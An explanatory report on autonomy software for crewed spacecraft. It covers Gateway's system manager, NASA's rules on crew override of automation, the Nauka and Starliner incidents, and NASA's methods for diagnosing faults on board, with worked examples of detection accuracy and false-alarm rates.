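The longer burn ended 56 minutes later, which pushed back some of the experiments that followed. The burn and these experiments each required the station to leave its normal thermal conditions, and at least ten hours had to separate these periods. The delayed experiments might then miss their time with a large antenna on Earth. The new plan also depended on when the engine failed. The manager was due to turn off the main engine's heaters 20 minutes before ignition. If the engine failed before then, the plan could omit this step, but if it failed afterwards, the heaters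 had to stay off until an hour after the longer burn.

The prototype detected the failures and produced a new plan in each scenario. It had to distinguish between only four possible faults, and its sensor data were always sufficient to do so. It also repaired a plan that the engineers had prepared in advance, which is easier than making one from scratch.

### Gateway's 21 days

NASA required Gateway to operate for up to 21 days without ground contact when no crew was aboard. At the laboratory manager's rate of one schedule every five minutes, Gateway would generate more than 6,000 schedules in that time with no controller to check them.

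In this layered design, each subsystem, such as power or cooling, had its own controls. A manager in each module supervised that module's subsystems, and the vehicle system manager coordinated the modules. *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024) divides the vehicle system manager's work into running the mission timeline, sharing resources, managing faults and controlling the vehicle. Information and decisions followed a strict hierarchy, which kept programs at different levels from making competing decisions.

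The first version would not have met the 21-day requirement. Anderson and Badger planned to launch it with full fault management but only enough planning capability to keep the vehicle safe. The final version would add the ability to continue normal operations for 21 days, even after failures.

Several countries and companies were supplying the modules, so the vehicle manager's developers had to work with simplified versions of the module managers until late in the project. Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger warned in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture* that the finished programs might interact in unexpected ways. The developers reduced this risk with "assume-guarantee contracts", which list what one program may assume about another and what it must guarantee in return. For example, if a module reports its available power every second, the vehicle manager might have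 to guarantee never to schedule more than that.

Before flight, a program called a model checker would search the possible states of a simplified model of the software for any that broke a contract. Dabney and colleagues considered it good at finding deadlocks, which ordinary tests often miss. Ground tests had missed the deadlock that stopped Remote Agent. During flight, another program would check live data against the contracts and alert the manager to any violation, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023).

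This checking could show that the software followed its rules, but not that the rules covered everything. Slides from NASA's Stennis Space Center (2023) argued that a set of prepared cases and solutions would never be complete, and that software built from one would become unmanageable at the level of autonomy Gateway needed. Planners like the one in the battery test partly avoid this problem because they can calculate responses to combinations of events that nobody listed. However, the diagnosis that starts the planning is still limited to the faults in its model.

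### Handing over to a crew

Gateway's manager would have had several levels of authority, from running the station by itself when no crew was aboard and Earth did little monitoring, to only advising when a crew was aboard and Earth was monitoring fully. Dabney and colleagues add that the crew could also take manual control.

These arrangements do not cover a Mars crew, who would be aboard without full support from Earth. The 21-day requirement applied only to an empty station, and the advisory mode assumed that controllers were watching. If the software on a Mars ship switched to an advisory role when the crew arrived, four people would have to take over its work without a ground team to share it. The software would therefore have to keep doing much of that work while the crew supervised.

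Badger found that nearly all systems run at or close to full operation for a short time before a crew arrives or after it leaves. The software manager would therefore do some of its most complicated work just before handing authority to the crew and just after regaining it. The 2018 test did not include this work because the engineers excluded dockings and departures.

The battery case suggests what a safe handover would involve. Suppose a crew docks while the manager is saving power. Before the hatch opens, the fans have to be running and the air monitor has to show that the cabin is safe. The crew then needs to know which equipment is still off, why, and what the manager will do next. At departure, the crew has to give the manager similar information. An astronaut may have closed a valve by hand or taken a pump out of automatic control, and the manager could mistake either for a fault or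 rely on equipment it can no longer command.

Controllers on Earth could check each step of a handover at the Moon. At Mars, the crew on the surface would be best placed to supervise their empty ship. Their radio contact with it would be intermittent but would not have the long delay of signals to and from Earth.

### European work

ESA also uses layers in its designs for autonomous spacecraft, though mostly for uncrewed ones. *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA* (Casasco, 2026) describes a supervisory layer that makes broad decisions, a middle layer that calculates how to carry them out, and a bottom layer that keeps the spacecraft on course. For the planned Venus probe EnVision, ESA's studies found that software could manage aerobraking for seven to nine days without help from Earth. Aerobraking lowers a spacecraft's orbit by repeatedly dipping it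 into the top of a planet's atmosphere. But Casasco judged that European onboard mission-planning software was still immature.

Casasco's slides also include the reminder "AUTONOMY ≠ AI". Most of the methods in NASA's habitat manager would count as autonomy without AI, since they rely on models and rules that engineers wrote. He recommended machine learning only where it improves on existing methods, and preferably in combination with them. Engineers still struggle to explain and verify learned components, which also complicates certifying them for crewed vehicles. Casasco thought an experiment in orbit would speed up their adoption.

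Airbus's ORBIT-STAR demonstrator, a possible candidate for use on a crewed spacecraft, monitors telemetry from a subsystem of Columbus, the European laboratory on the Station. According to ESA's *Using AI for more reliable space missions* (2025), it detects problems, tries to anticipate them, and chooses actions within set guidelines to prevent further damage. It also records its decisions so that it can improve, and sends data about each fault to the ground.

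ESA's description gives little basis for judging how well this works. It omits the subsystem, the data Airbus used, and the numbers of detected faults and false alarms. As with the water analyser, those numbers would show whether the software can find real faults or only recognise normal operation. At the time, the developers had not installed the system on the real module. They proposed putting a computing platform aboard Columbus next, so that they could try AI on specific subsystems.

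### From Gateway to a Moon Base

On 24 March 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that the agency would "pause Gateway in its current form" and focus on the lunar surface (Deccan Chronicle, *NASA to Pause Orbital Lunar Station Project*). Hallam's *NASA plans moon base instead of orbital lunar station* (2026) calls the decision a cancellation and puts the cost of a moon base at about $20 billion over seven years. Scientific American's *NASA unveils ambitious new moon base plans* (2026) reports a cost of $30 billion for a permanent presence at the lunar south pole by 2036.

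NASA has since assigned Gateway's power and propulsion module to a Mars mission called Space Reactor-1 Freedom, according to Moon Monday's *Ignition, not yet liftoff, of NASA’s ambitious Artemis Moonbase plan*. RBC-Ukraine, citing Ars Technica, reported that work had stopped on HALO, the module that would have held the first living quarters. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had directly confirmed an order to stop.

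In August, NASA and Northrop Grumman announced plans to reuse technology from HALO in three demonstration missions on the lunar surface. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) lists autonomy among the technologies they are to develop, along with power, temperature control and communications. The equipment is meant to survive the lunar night and later join a lasting base near the south pole.

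How much autonomy the base needs depends largely on how often crews visit and how long they stay. NASA wants to work up to one crewed mission every six months, according to The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026). If each crew stayed for 30 days, the base would be empty for about five months at a time. Controllers could still command it with only seconds of delay whenever they had a link, so its software would mainly have to handle urgent faults, gaps in communication and routine work that would be expensive to staff from Earth.

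The base will also need to plan its energy use much further ahead than the habitat in the 2018 test. The habitat's power management software planned two hours ahead and had to handle 55 minutes of darkness. Night lasts about two weeks over most of the Moon, though some high ground near the poles has much shorter periods of darkness. Aaseng and colleagues had already proposed adding a planner that looked 24 hours ahead. That would still be too short for a two-week night, because equipment left on early in the night could use energy that the heaters need near the end.

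## Crew override: the rules up to 2024 and the flights that tested them

Astronauts who board a spacecraft that has been running itself need ways to take control from its software. NASA requires this for human-rating, its certification that a space system is fit to carry people. The certification covers particular missions, and a vehicle must have it before its first crewed flight.

NASA (2023) published the technical conditions as a standard, *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating*, moving them unchanged from an older document, NPR 8705.2. NASA's own experts submitted many comments, which the agency deferred to a later revision that would adapt the rules to its Moon and Mars plans and its partnerships with private companies.

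### What the 2023 standard requires

The general rule is that a crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the vehicle wherever the mission requires it, or where doing so would prevent a catastrophe or an early return to Earth. A catastrophe means the death or permanent disability of someone aboard, or the loss of a major part of the vehicle that could lead to either. The crew does not need a separate control for every part. For example, a throttle that moves several of an engine's propellant valves together is enough, because nobody could work the valves individually.

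Under paragraph 4.4.2, the crew must be able to overrule "higher level software control and automation", such as an automatic abort or a change in the vehicle's configuration or operating mode. A vehicle system manager like Gateway's is automation of this kind. The only exception is when switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The managers of each spacecraft programme and NASA's technical authorities, who oversee safety independently, decide how to apply the rule and record their decision before the vehicle flies.

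Paragraph 4.5.1 requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's path and orientation by hand. NASA prefers a separate flight control system that bypasses failures in the main one. At minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and send commands straight to the flight control system. Choosing from a list of options from the guidance software does not count as manual control. The requirement does not apply during the climb through the atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), when a small departure from the planned path could overload or overheat the rocket.

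During launch, if the vehicle detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, it must start an abort without waiting for a human command, because people would react too slowly. The crew and the ground must each be able to start an abort as well, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

Paragraph 4.3.9 requires that functions whose loss would be catastrophic can operate autonomously. The standard defines this as independence from Earth, so an astronaut could do the work. But NASA's *HR-39*, the software handbook's guidance on the same paragraph, calls for vital systems that can put themselves in a safe state without the crew, who might be absent or incapacitated. NASA's standard for human factors in spaceflight also defines "autonomous" differently, as working without human intervention. A designer who gave a vital task to an astronaut could therefore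 satisfy the wording of 4.3.9 but not the guidance on it.

### How the wording changed

The rule on flying by hand has gone through several versions. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a set of slides from 2011, compares four of them.

| Year | When the crew must be able to fly by hand |
|---|---|
| 1998 | In every phase of flight |
| 2003 | During ascent, where the vehicle's structural, thermal and performance margins allow it |
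| 2005 | In every phase, if a person can stay within those margins without killing or permanently disabling anyone |
| 2008 | Always, except in the atmospheric part of ascent if tight margins cancel the benefit |

The 2005 version of the rules let designers argue, for any phase of flight, that manual control was too dangerous. The 2008 version allowed that argument only for a few minutes of the launch, and the 2023 standard keeps the 2008 wording.

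Engineers argued mostly about crew override during ascent. The Saturn rockets and the Space Shuttle both let astronauts steer by hand, but no crew did so in decades of flights. A Shuttle flight rule prohibited manual steering for the first 90 seconds, and it had little value around the time air pressure on the vehicle peaked. This makes the capability hard to justify by experience, although the same could be said of many emergency systems.

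NASA relaxed a related rule much more. In 2003, it required redundant, separately written software to control the vehicle during launch, re-entry and other fast-moving phases. The model was the Shuttle, which had four main computers running the same program and a fifth running a different one, in case a single programming error stopped all four. The crew could switch between the two programs. The 2005 version of the rule allowed other methods, and the 2008 version required only some way to limit the harm from dangerous software behaviour.

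Under the new rule, designers in NASA's Constellation programme, which aimed to return astronauts to the Moon, made different choices about backup software for two vehicles. The Ares rocket's designers decided against it because the flight was short and they judged the risk too low to justify the expense. The Orion capsule's designers chose a backup with different hardware and software, which would do only enough to get the crew through the crisis while the main software recovered.

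The plans for Orion also included ways for the crew to keep breathing, communicate and control essential electrical loads without any computer or network. For an emergency return, the crew would be able to control the capsule's roll and set off its pyrotechnic devices by hand. Unlike the manual control in the 1997 chamber test, these backups would not depend on the automation's own software.

### Rules for deep space

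*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out NASA's requirements for crewed systems beyond low Earth orbit, except Orion, its rocket and their ground systems, which remain under NPR 8705.2. It keeps the override rule from the 2023 standard. It removes the exception from the rule on flying by hand, but still includes an explanatory note that manual control may bring no benefit early in a launch.

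Independence from Earth receives more attention. Programmes should aim to make critical functions fully independent of outside control, but the vehicle may rely on Earth to control a slowly developing hazard if another spacecraft is there to take the crew home. This exception makes sense near the Moon, which is days from Earth, but it would help a Mars crew little because they could not get home quickly.

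The 2024 document also explains why a crew may be unable to rescue a vehicle from its software. Redundant computers often run identical copies of a program, so one unexpected condition can stop them all at once. The only remedy may be to restart them, and the harm may come before they are running again. Bayt lists three ways to deal with this:

1. Provide a different backup system that can prevent the catastrophe.
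2. Restore the software before the harm occurs.
3. Accept the risk and document the reasons.

The third option applies when a full backup is unreasonable or when a phase of flight leaves too little time for recovery. NASA calls such phases "blackout zones", a term unrelated to radio blackouts. During one, a crew could have the formal right to override the automation but no working computer to carry out their commands.

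ESA has never launched astronauts in its own vehicle, so European astronauts fly under the rules of the partner that carries them. The European standard for spacecraft operability, ECSS-E-ST-70-11, defines four levels of onboard autonomy. At the lowest, controllers on the ground run the mission, and at the highest, the software receives goals and works out how to meet them. The levels describe how much a spacecraft depends on the ground, but they don't specify which of the software's actions an astronaut aboard must be able to stop.

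### Three kinds of override

People use "override" for three different acts, and NASA's rules treat each one differently.

| What the crew does | Example | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Flies by hand | Steers a capsule towards a docking port | Paragraph 4.5.1 |
| Inhibits an automatic response | Cancels an abort, or stops software from shutting down a cooling loop | Paragraph 4.4.2, if the automation works at the level of the whole vehicle; otherwise the general rule on crew control |
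| Refuses a recommendation | Leaves a pump running after software advises replacing it | No override rule |

The override rules probably leave out advice because an astronaut can refuse it by doing nothing. The greater danger is that the crew accepts bad advice, as astronauts did with the water analyser on the Station in the 2010s. A right to refuse does little to prevent this when the crew has no reason to suspect a mistake.

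In September 2023, NASA added 14 requirements on automated and robotic systems to its human factors standard, and it lists ten of them among those needed for human-rating. They include one on the ability to override and shut down automation and robots, one on the clarity of decision aids (tools that help a person choose), and one on telling users about the limits of those aids. NASA made no material changes to these 14 when it revised the standard in July 2026, although it did change the requirements on how people enable, inhibit and suppress alarms (NASA, 2026).

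These requirements partly cover AI advice, because any program that advises the crew is a decision aid, whether it uses a fault model or a language model. Judging by their titles, none of them is specifically about AI. Limits are easier to disclose for a model-based diagnostic program than for a language model. The diagnostic program's makers can list the faults its model covers and warn that it will miss the rest, but a language model's makers cannot draw up such a list because they do not know in advance which questions it will answer wrongly.

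The design of advisory software can also shift control away from the crew. If software recommends closing a valve and waits for approval, the crew can refuse by doing nothing. If it instead closes the valve after 60 seconds unless someone objects, the crew needs a way to block the action. If the software offers a choice of three valves to close and the crew can operate them only through the software, the crew can refuse every suggestion and still be unable to do what it thinks is right. NASA rejects this last arrangement for steering a spacecraft but has no equally explicit rule against it for life support or electrical power.

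### Nauka: no switch on board

On 29 July 2021, about three hours after the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked, its thrusters began to fire and turned the whole Station, causing its most serious loss of orientation in recent years. Nobody within reach had a control to stop them. Vladimir Solovyov, who led the Russian segment's flight control, blamed a brief software failure that had triggered a command to move the module away from the Station, although it was already attached.

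Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director in charge that day, later told *The New York Times* that Nauka could accept commands only directly from a ground station in Russia. The Station would not pass over one for another 70 minutes. On this account, neither Houston nor the seven people aboard could switch the thrusters off. Controllers fought the rotation with thrusters on another Russian module and then on a docked cargo ship. The Station turned about one and a half times before they regained control, roughly 45 minutes after losing it.

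The crew and controllers knew within minutes that something was wrong, and turning off the thrusters was the obvious response, but they had no connection to the module. Nauka was built to Russian requirements, but NASA's 2023 standard shows how a rule could prevent a similar problem. It requires that when an uncrewed spacecraft approaches a crewed one, the people aboard can at least order it to stop, continue or back away. NASA counts docking and hatch opening as part of the approach. A ship or base assembled from several countries' modules would need a similar rule covering every module with its own engines for as long as it stays attached.

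Russian controllers had to wait longer to act than the 44 minutes a radio signal takes to travel to Mars and back when the planet is farthest from Earth. The position of the ground stations, not distance, caused the delay, but it made remote override useless just as a Mars signal delay would.

### Starliner: manual control with failing thrusters

Barry Wilmore, who had sheltered during the false ammonia alarm in 2015, commanded the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule with Sunita Williams. The flight plan included tests of manual flying. On 6 June 2024, as Starliner approached the Station, several of its small manoeuvring thrusters failed one after another.

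Wilmore told Ars Technica in 2025 that he was flying the approach by hand when the fourth thruster failed, and he could no longer control the capsule's motion in every direction. He was unsure whether it could dock or return safely to Earth. Controllers in Houston then asked him to take his hands off the controls so they could reset the thrusters remotely. Enough thrusters recovered for the automatic system to complete the docking.

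Manual control helped hold position while people worked on the problem, but it could not fix the problem. Under NASA's rule, the crew must be able to fly any path "within the capability of the flight control system", and each failed thruster reduces that capability. An astronaut who bypasses faulty guidance software still needs engines that respond. In this case, the pilot had to give up manual control and let someone else issue commands for the repair.

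Houston could do this because its commands reached Starliner almost at once. A crew near Mars would need the reset function on board and enough data to know which thrusters were safe to restart. It would also need at least two people, one to hold the spacecraft steady and another to work through the diagnosis.

Later ground tests pointed to heat, which could make a seal inside a thruster swell and restrict propellant flow. NASA brought Starliner home without its crew in September 2024. In February 2026 the agency published its investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because the capsule had lost manoeuvrability close to the Station. The investigators faulted the hardware, gaps in how Boeing and NASA had qualified it for flight, and the programme's leadership. None of these problems was in the manual controls, and Wilmore's flying limited the consequences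 of decisions made long before launch.

### Artemis II: flying by hand on purpose

Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, included a planned test of manual flying. Computers normally guide the Orion capsule, but before it left Earth orbit, the crew used hand controllers to manoeuvre near their rocket's spent upper stage. The stage was a practice target for the dockings that later missions will need.

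Such a test is relevant to another NASA rule, that a crewed spacecraft must handle well when people fly it. Pilots rate how much effort a task takes on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. A spacecraft that is working normally must score between 1 and 3, but NASA accepts somewhat worse handling for a difficult manoeuvre or after a failure. Engineers can estimate the ratings in a simulator, but a flight shows how the real thrusters and displays behave.

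The Artemis II crew chose when to take manual control, knew the spacecraft was working and were in contact with Houston. Taking over from automation that has just made a mistake is harder, because the astronaut must first recognise the mistake and then understand a situation that the software has been managing. In a note to its standard, NASA acknowledges this need for information and warns that nobody can fly safely by hand without displays, instruments, video or windows to show what the spacecraft is doing. The piloting test was also not relevant to the other two kinds of override, because a crew that can dock perfectly by hand may still have no good way to judge whether software is right to shut down a life-support machine.

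### When a crew has time to override

The time budget for dealing with an anomaly applies to override as well. Taking over can help only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + taking over < time until the harm is irreversible

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the situation.

| Situation | Time the crew needs | Time available | Can override help? |
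|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an automatic launch abort is necessary | 5 seconds | 1 second | No |
| Stopping a wrong thruster firing near a station, with an astronaut watching | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | Yes |
| The same, with the astronaut in another module | 90 seconds | 30 seconds | No |
| Restarting a cooling pump that software stopped because of a bad sensor | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | Yes |
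| The same, after asking Earth one question from 22 light-minutes away | 64 minutes | 40 minutes | No |

Designers can reduce the time a crew needs to respond to a fault and increase the time it has. A clear display helps the crew understand a fault sooner, and an alarm that sounds throughout the vehicle helps them notice it sooner. Bayt's deep-space rules require that alarms about faults in critical systems reach the crew wherever they are, in time to act. Software can also leave the crew more time by choosing actions that are easier to undo, such as closing a valve for ten minutes rather than venting a tank into space.

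Time alone is not enough, because the crew also has to judge whether the automation is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Let *W* be the harm from leaving a wrong action in place, and *C* the harm from cancelling a right one. Overriding reduces the expected harm if

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *W*)

If cancelling a necessary abort would be 99 times as bad as going through with an unnecessary one, the crew should cancel only when it is more than 99 percent sure that the abort is a mistake. If the two errors are equally bad, the crew should cancel whenever the abort is more likely than not to be a mistake. During the false ammonia alarm, reopening the hatches to a real leak could have killed the crew, while staying in the Russian segment mainly meant losing time and cooling. The crew therefore had good reason to stay there even after controllers began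 to doubt the alarm.

### Should a crew be able to override everything?

A universal right of override would remove the exception in paragraph 4.4.2 and let the crew override every automatic action. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) supports the general principle in a policy statement on AI. It regards the ability to override AI as essential to safety, particularly in safety-critical situations, along with the ability to understand what the system can do and when to trust it.

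Software gives engineers good reason to want this protection. According to NASA's 2023 standard, it is very difficult to prove that a complex program will never behave dangerously. Remote Agent's deadlock, for example, had never occurred in ground tests. Software can also work as designed but in the wrong circumstances. The power manager NASA tested in 2018 had priorities that suited only an empty habitat, and an astronaut inside would know that the habitat was occupied.

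There is also good reason to withhold override in some cases, since each new control is one more that someone could press by mistake. NASA requires that a vehicle survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even when something else has already failed. Making an automatic response easier to cancel makes this requirement harder to meet.

Some protections are also valuable because they need no decision from anyone. The Russian Soyuz capsule has a backup mode called ballistic entry, which gives up precise steering for a simpler descent. When a fault put the capsule carrying the Station's Expedition 6 crew into this mode, it landed short of its target. The crew came down alive but had to wait in a survival situation because the recovery teams did not have an accurate location. Engineers later added a system to report the capsule's position, which worked when another Soyuz made a ballistic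 entry at the end of Expedition 15.

The time comparison and the potential harm from a wrong decision suggest that each side is right about different actions. For a launch abort or a fast leak, the automation should act first, and the crew's authority should begin once the immediate danger has passed. For slower actions, such as switching equipment off or changing a schedule, the crew can usually understand the situation in time and should be able to stop the software. The exception in 4.4.2 roughly matches this division.

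Its weakness is that officials decide before the flight which overrides are too dangerous to allow, so they can only consider the failures they have imagined. Nobody had foreseen Apollo 14's faulty abort switch, and people on Earth had to invent an override for it.

A Mars crew could not count on that help, so it would be safer with a way to disable even a protected automatic response. Obstacles such as a guarded switch, a second astronaut's agreement and a display of the likely consequences would make accidental use unlikely while keeping the option open for a failure that the designers missed. The control would be unsuitable for responses that have to work within seconds, because the crew would have to disable them in advance. It would also add equipment that could fail, so engineers would have to decide for each system whether the control was worth adding.

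## 2023 to 2026: fault diagnosis for crews who cannot wait for Earth

An astronaut deciding whether to override a machine needs to know what has gone wrong, and on the Station that diagnosis usually comes from Houston. NASA's Mars Campaign Office, which prepares technology for crewed Mars missions, now runs the Earth Independent Operations programme to move more of this work on board. The programme's aim is narrower than its name suggests, since NASA's (2025) request for information to industry described crews operating without ground support "for short periods of time" during critical operations.

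*MCO Earth Independent Operations (EIO) Domain* (2026), a machine-written summary of NASA's project records, dates the programme from 2023 and lists five projects.

| Project | Main work | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly Response | Diagnosing faults and preparing responses | 2024–2030 |
| Crew Interaction | Displays and decision aids | 2024–2030 |
| Vehicle Systems | Test equipment for life support, power and flight computers | 2024–2031 |
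| Data Integration | Collecting and labelling the data that diagnostic software needs | 2024–2034 |
| Mission Management | A physics model of the whole vehicle, and a "playbook" of fault responses based on it | 2024–2036 |

Engineers in the Vehicle Systems project are adding sensors to a life-support testbed, normally used to check hardware, so that it can also produce examples of normal and faulty operation to train software.

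### Who handles which fault

On the Station, automatic software and ground experts respond to faults. For the Moon and Mars, Vera adds the crew, supported by physics models, rules and machine learning. He describes astronauts as "sensors and hypothesis generators" because they can smell smoke, feel a vibration or suspect a cause that the software has not identified.

Vera (2022) argued that Earth will always have more people and expertise than the crew, so who handles a fault depends on its time to effect, which is how long it takes to do harm. The crew and the software have to deal with a fault that will do harm in an hour, but they can refer a fault to Houston if it will take a week, unless the Sun is blocking the radio link.

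NASA issued its request in December 2025, with answers due on 26 January 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026) gives a later deadline of 18 February. The request was for planning only and did not commit NASA to buy anything. It divides Anomaly Response into five parts:

1. System diagnostics detects anomalies and ranks the known faults that could explain them.
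2. Fault hypothesis generation deals with unknown faults, and combines the results of several diagnostic tools.
3. Procedure synthesis writes new steps for investigating a fault, making the system safe or repairing it.
4. Procedure validation checks that the new steps will not endanger the crew or the mission, or use up spares and backups unnecessarily.
5. Crew decision support shows the crew what they need to know to choose a response.

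NASA is testing these tools on power distribution equipment, a urine processor and a carbon dioxide scrubber. The first part is the most advanced. Wu writes in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* that the hardest remaining challenge is software that can solve unanticipated problems.

### Comparing readings with a physics model

Electrical power is useful for finding faults because nearly everything aboard draws it. NASA's engineers treat it as a "heartbeat". For instance, a pump that starts to stick may draw more current before anything else seems wrong.

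The simplest alarm is a limit check, which goes off when a reading leaves a fixed range. Setting the range is a compromise, because a narrow one causes false alarms and a wide one misses small faults. In 2023, Carbone and Loparo, in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Spacecraft Electrical Power Systems*, combined limit checks on individual devices with a physics model of the whole power system. They left out machine learning because it was hard to verify for flight. Marc Carbone, of NASA's Glenn Research Center, and colleagues there and at Ames later added it, creating a three-stage hybrid.

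The first stage is a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a system from imperfect readings. It uses the physics model to predict what the sensors should show next, then subtracts the prediction from what they do show:

ν(*k*) = *z*(*k*) − *H* × *x*(*k*)

Here *z*(*k*) is the set of readings at moment *k*, and *x*(*k*) is the predicted state of the system. *H* converts that state into the readings it should produce. The innovation, ν, is the difference between the actual readings and the predicted ones.

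Suppose a cable feeds a pump and has a current sensor at each end. (The numbers here are invented.) The model predicts 10 amps at both ends, but the sensors read 10.6 amps where the cable starts and 10.04 at the pump, which are 0.6 and 0.04 amps above the prediction. A limit check set at 12 amps would not flag either reading. If ordinary noise has a typical spread of 0.2 amps, the difference at the pump is only 0.2 times that spread, but the difference at the start of the cable is 3 times the spread, which is large enough to be suspicious.

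The pattern also suggests that about half an amp is leaving the cable before reaching the pump, because an overloaded pump would raise both readings. The current may be leaking through a high resistance into the spacecraft's structure, known as a high-impedance fault. On a 120-volt line, the leak would release about 67 watts of heat without tripping the ordinary protection. A faulty first sensor would give the same pattern, so the software would need another reading from further up the line to tell a leak from a sensor fault.

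After each comparison, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the new readings. This lets it follow normal changes, but it can also adjust to a fault that grows slowly enough and fail to detect it.

### Grouping the differences

The second stage, fuzzy clustering, sorts the differences into groups that represent normal operation and known faults. A point can belong partly to several groups. With a common setting of the method, and with *d* as the distance from the point to the centre of a group,

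membership in one group = (1/*d*²) ÷ (sum of 1/*d*² over all groups)

In the pump example, the point is (3, 0.2). Suppose there are only two groups, normal operation centred on (0, 0) and an overloaded pump centred on (3, 3). The squared distances to these centres are 9.04 and 7.84, so the point is 46 percent "normal" and 54 percent "overloaded", although neither label is correct.

A reading's cluster memberships always add up to 100 percent, so an unfamiliar fault can look like a mixture of familiar conditions. The distances are more informative, because the point is about three units from both centres and a normal reading would usually be closer to the centre of its own cluster. *AI-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Carbone, 2024), a set of slides that predates the hybrid's reported results, treats events outside the regular clusters as a sign of abnormal behaviour.

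The third stage is XGBoost, a classifier that engineers train on labelled examples. It builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the data and corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. XGBoost then adds up the trees' scores and converts the total, *s*, into a probability of a fault, usually with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)). A total of 2.2, for example, becomes a probability of 90 percent.

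### The reported accuracy

The performance figures come second-hand from the *MCO Earth Independent Operations (EIO) Domain* summary, which attributes them to a paper by Carbone, Muscatello and colleagues, so they should be treated as provisional.

| Method and test | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Kalman filter with a fixed threshold, known faults | 92.1% |
| Kalman filter and clustering, known faults | 89.9% |
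| All three stages, known faults | 97.4% |
| All three stages, a fault absent from the training data | 92.33% |

Clustering alone made the results slightly worse, and they improved only when the engineers added the trained classifier. The tests used a detailed simulation and data from real hardware, but covered only one branch of a direct-current power system.

The summary reports 97.4 percent as both an accuracy and an F1 score. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of faults that the detector finds, and does not count the times it correctly raises no alarm. The two scores can be equal, but neither measures how often a crew would get false alarms.

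The unseen fault was a high-impedance fault like the one in the example. The summary presents 92.33 percent as a measure of how well the method can find faults that NASA's engineers have not anticipated, but that is too broad a claim for a test of one fault type. The result shows that the detector can notice a fault it was not trained to recognise, which a program that only matches known faults cannot do. However, the engineers chose the fault, and it disturbed currents that the model predicted and the sensors measured. A loose connector that fails only when warm, or two faults that hide each other, could be much harder to notice.

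Repeating the test would improve the estimate for this fault but reveal little about others. If engineers could pick unfamiliar fault types at random and the detector caught the first one, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would catch at least 5 percent of such types. To show with the same confidence that it would catch at least 90 percent, the detector would have to catch all of 29 randomly picked types, because a detector with a 90 percent catch rate would do that just under 5 percent of the time (0.9^29). After the detector catches an unfamiliar fault, the crew still has to find out what it is.

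### False alarms over a long mission

The system-wide software in Carbone and Loparo's design receives new readings once a second. At that rate, it would make about 95 million checks in three years. If 2.6 percent of those checks were wrong, it would make more than 2,200 mistakes a day.

The next table assumes that ten real faults occur in three years and that the detector catches 92.33 percent of them, or about nine. The false-alarm rates are invented.

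| Chance of a false alarm at each check | False alarms in three years | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 95,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | About 95 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 million | About 1 | 91% |

The Station has averaged 29 "Class 2" alarms a year, according to Vera. These require immediate action to prevent injury, death or damage. A single detector on a single system, with one false alarm in a million checks, would add slightly more than 29 alarms a year.

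Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious readings in a row. If noise independently makes 1 percent of readings look suspicious, five in a row would occur by chance about once in 10 billion tries. The expected number of false alarms over three years would fall to about 0.01, but real faults would be detected a few seconds later.

But many errors are not independent. As a pump ages, it may draw slightly more current than the model predicts at every check, so waiting for five readings would not help. Somebody would have to notice that the model is out of date and correct it. Until then, the crew might learn to ignore the alarm, as astronauts ignored the anomaly detector on the water analyser.

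### Investigating an unfamiliar fault

After an alarm goes off, the crew needs possible causes and a way to choose between them. NASA wants software that can give partial answers, such as "Unknown Fault in Component B" or an unknown electrical fault somewhere in a subsystem. A partial answer may be enough to choose a safe response, because a crew can cut the power to a component without knowing which part of it broke.

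NASA also wants the software to use what astronauts report, including test results, observations such as "I smell smoke", and hunches that a particular cause is wrong. One way to combine these reports is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each cause by how likely the new evidence would be if that cause were true.

Suppose a pump in the urine processor draws too much current, and an astronaut then hears it grinding. The probabilities are again invented.

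| Cause | Before | Chance of grinding if this is the cause | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked line | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Worn bearing | 30% | 60% | 73% |
| Something else | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The worn bearing is now the best explanation. The last row is the weak point because nobody can say how likely an unknown fault is to make a grinding noise. If that chance were 60 percent instead of 20 percent, the probability of "something else" would rise to 37 percent and the probability of a worn bearing would fall to 55 percent. A display that showed only the leading cause would hide this uncertainty from a crew about to take the pump apart. Programs built on language models can help collect such reports, but they also have difficulty with causes that nobody has listed.

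### Predicting the time to effect

The crew also needs to know how long it has. For a quantity that changes steadily,

time to effect = (danger limit − current value) ÷ rate of change

If a scrubber fails when carbon dioxide is at 3 millimetres of mercury, and the level rises by 0.2 to 0.3 an hour, it will reach a limit of 6 in 10 to 15 hours. The crew should plan for 10. That is enough time for several exchanges with Earth, even from the far side of the Sun, if the radio link works.

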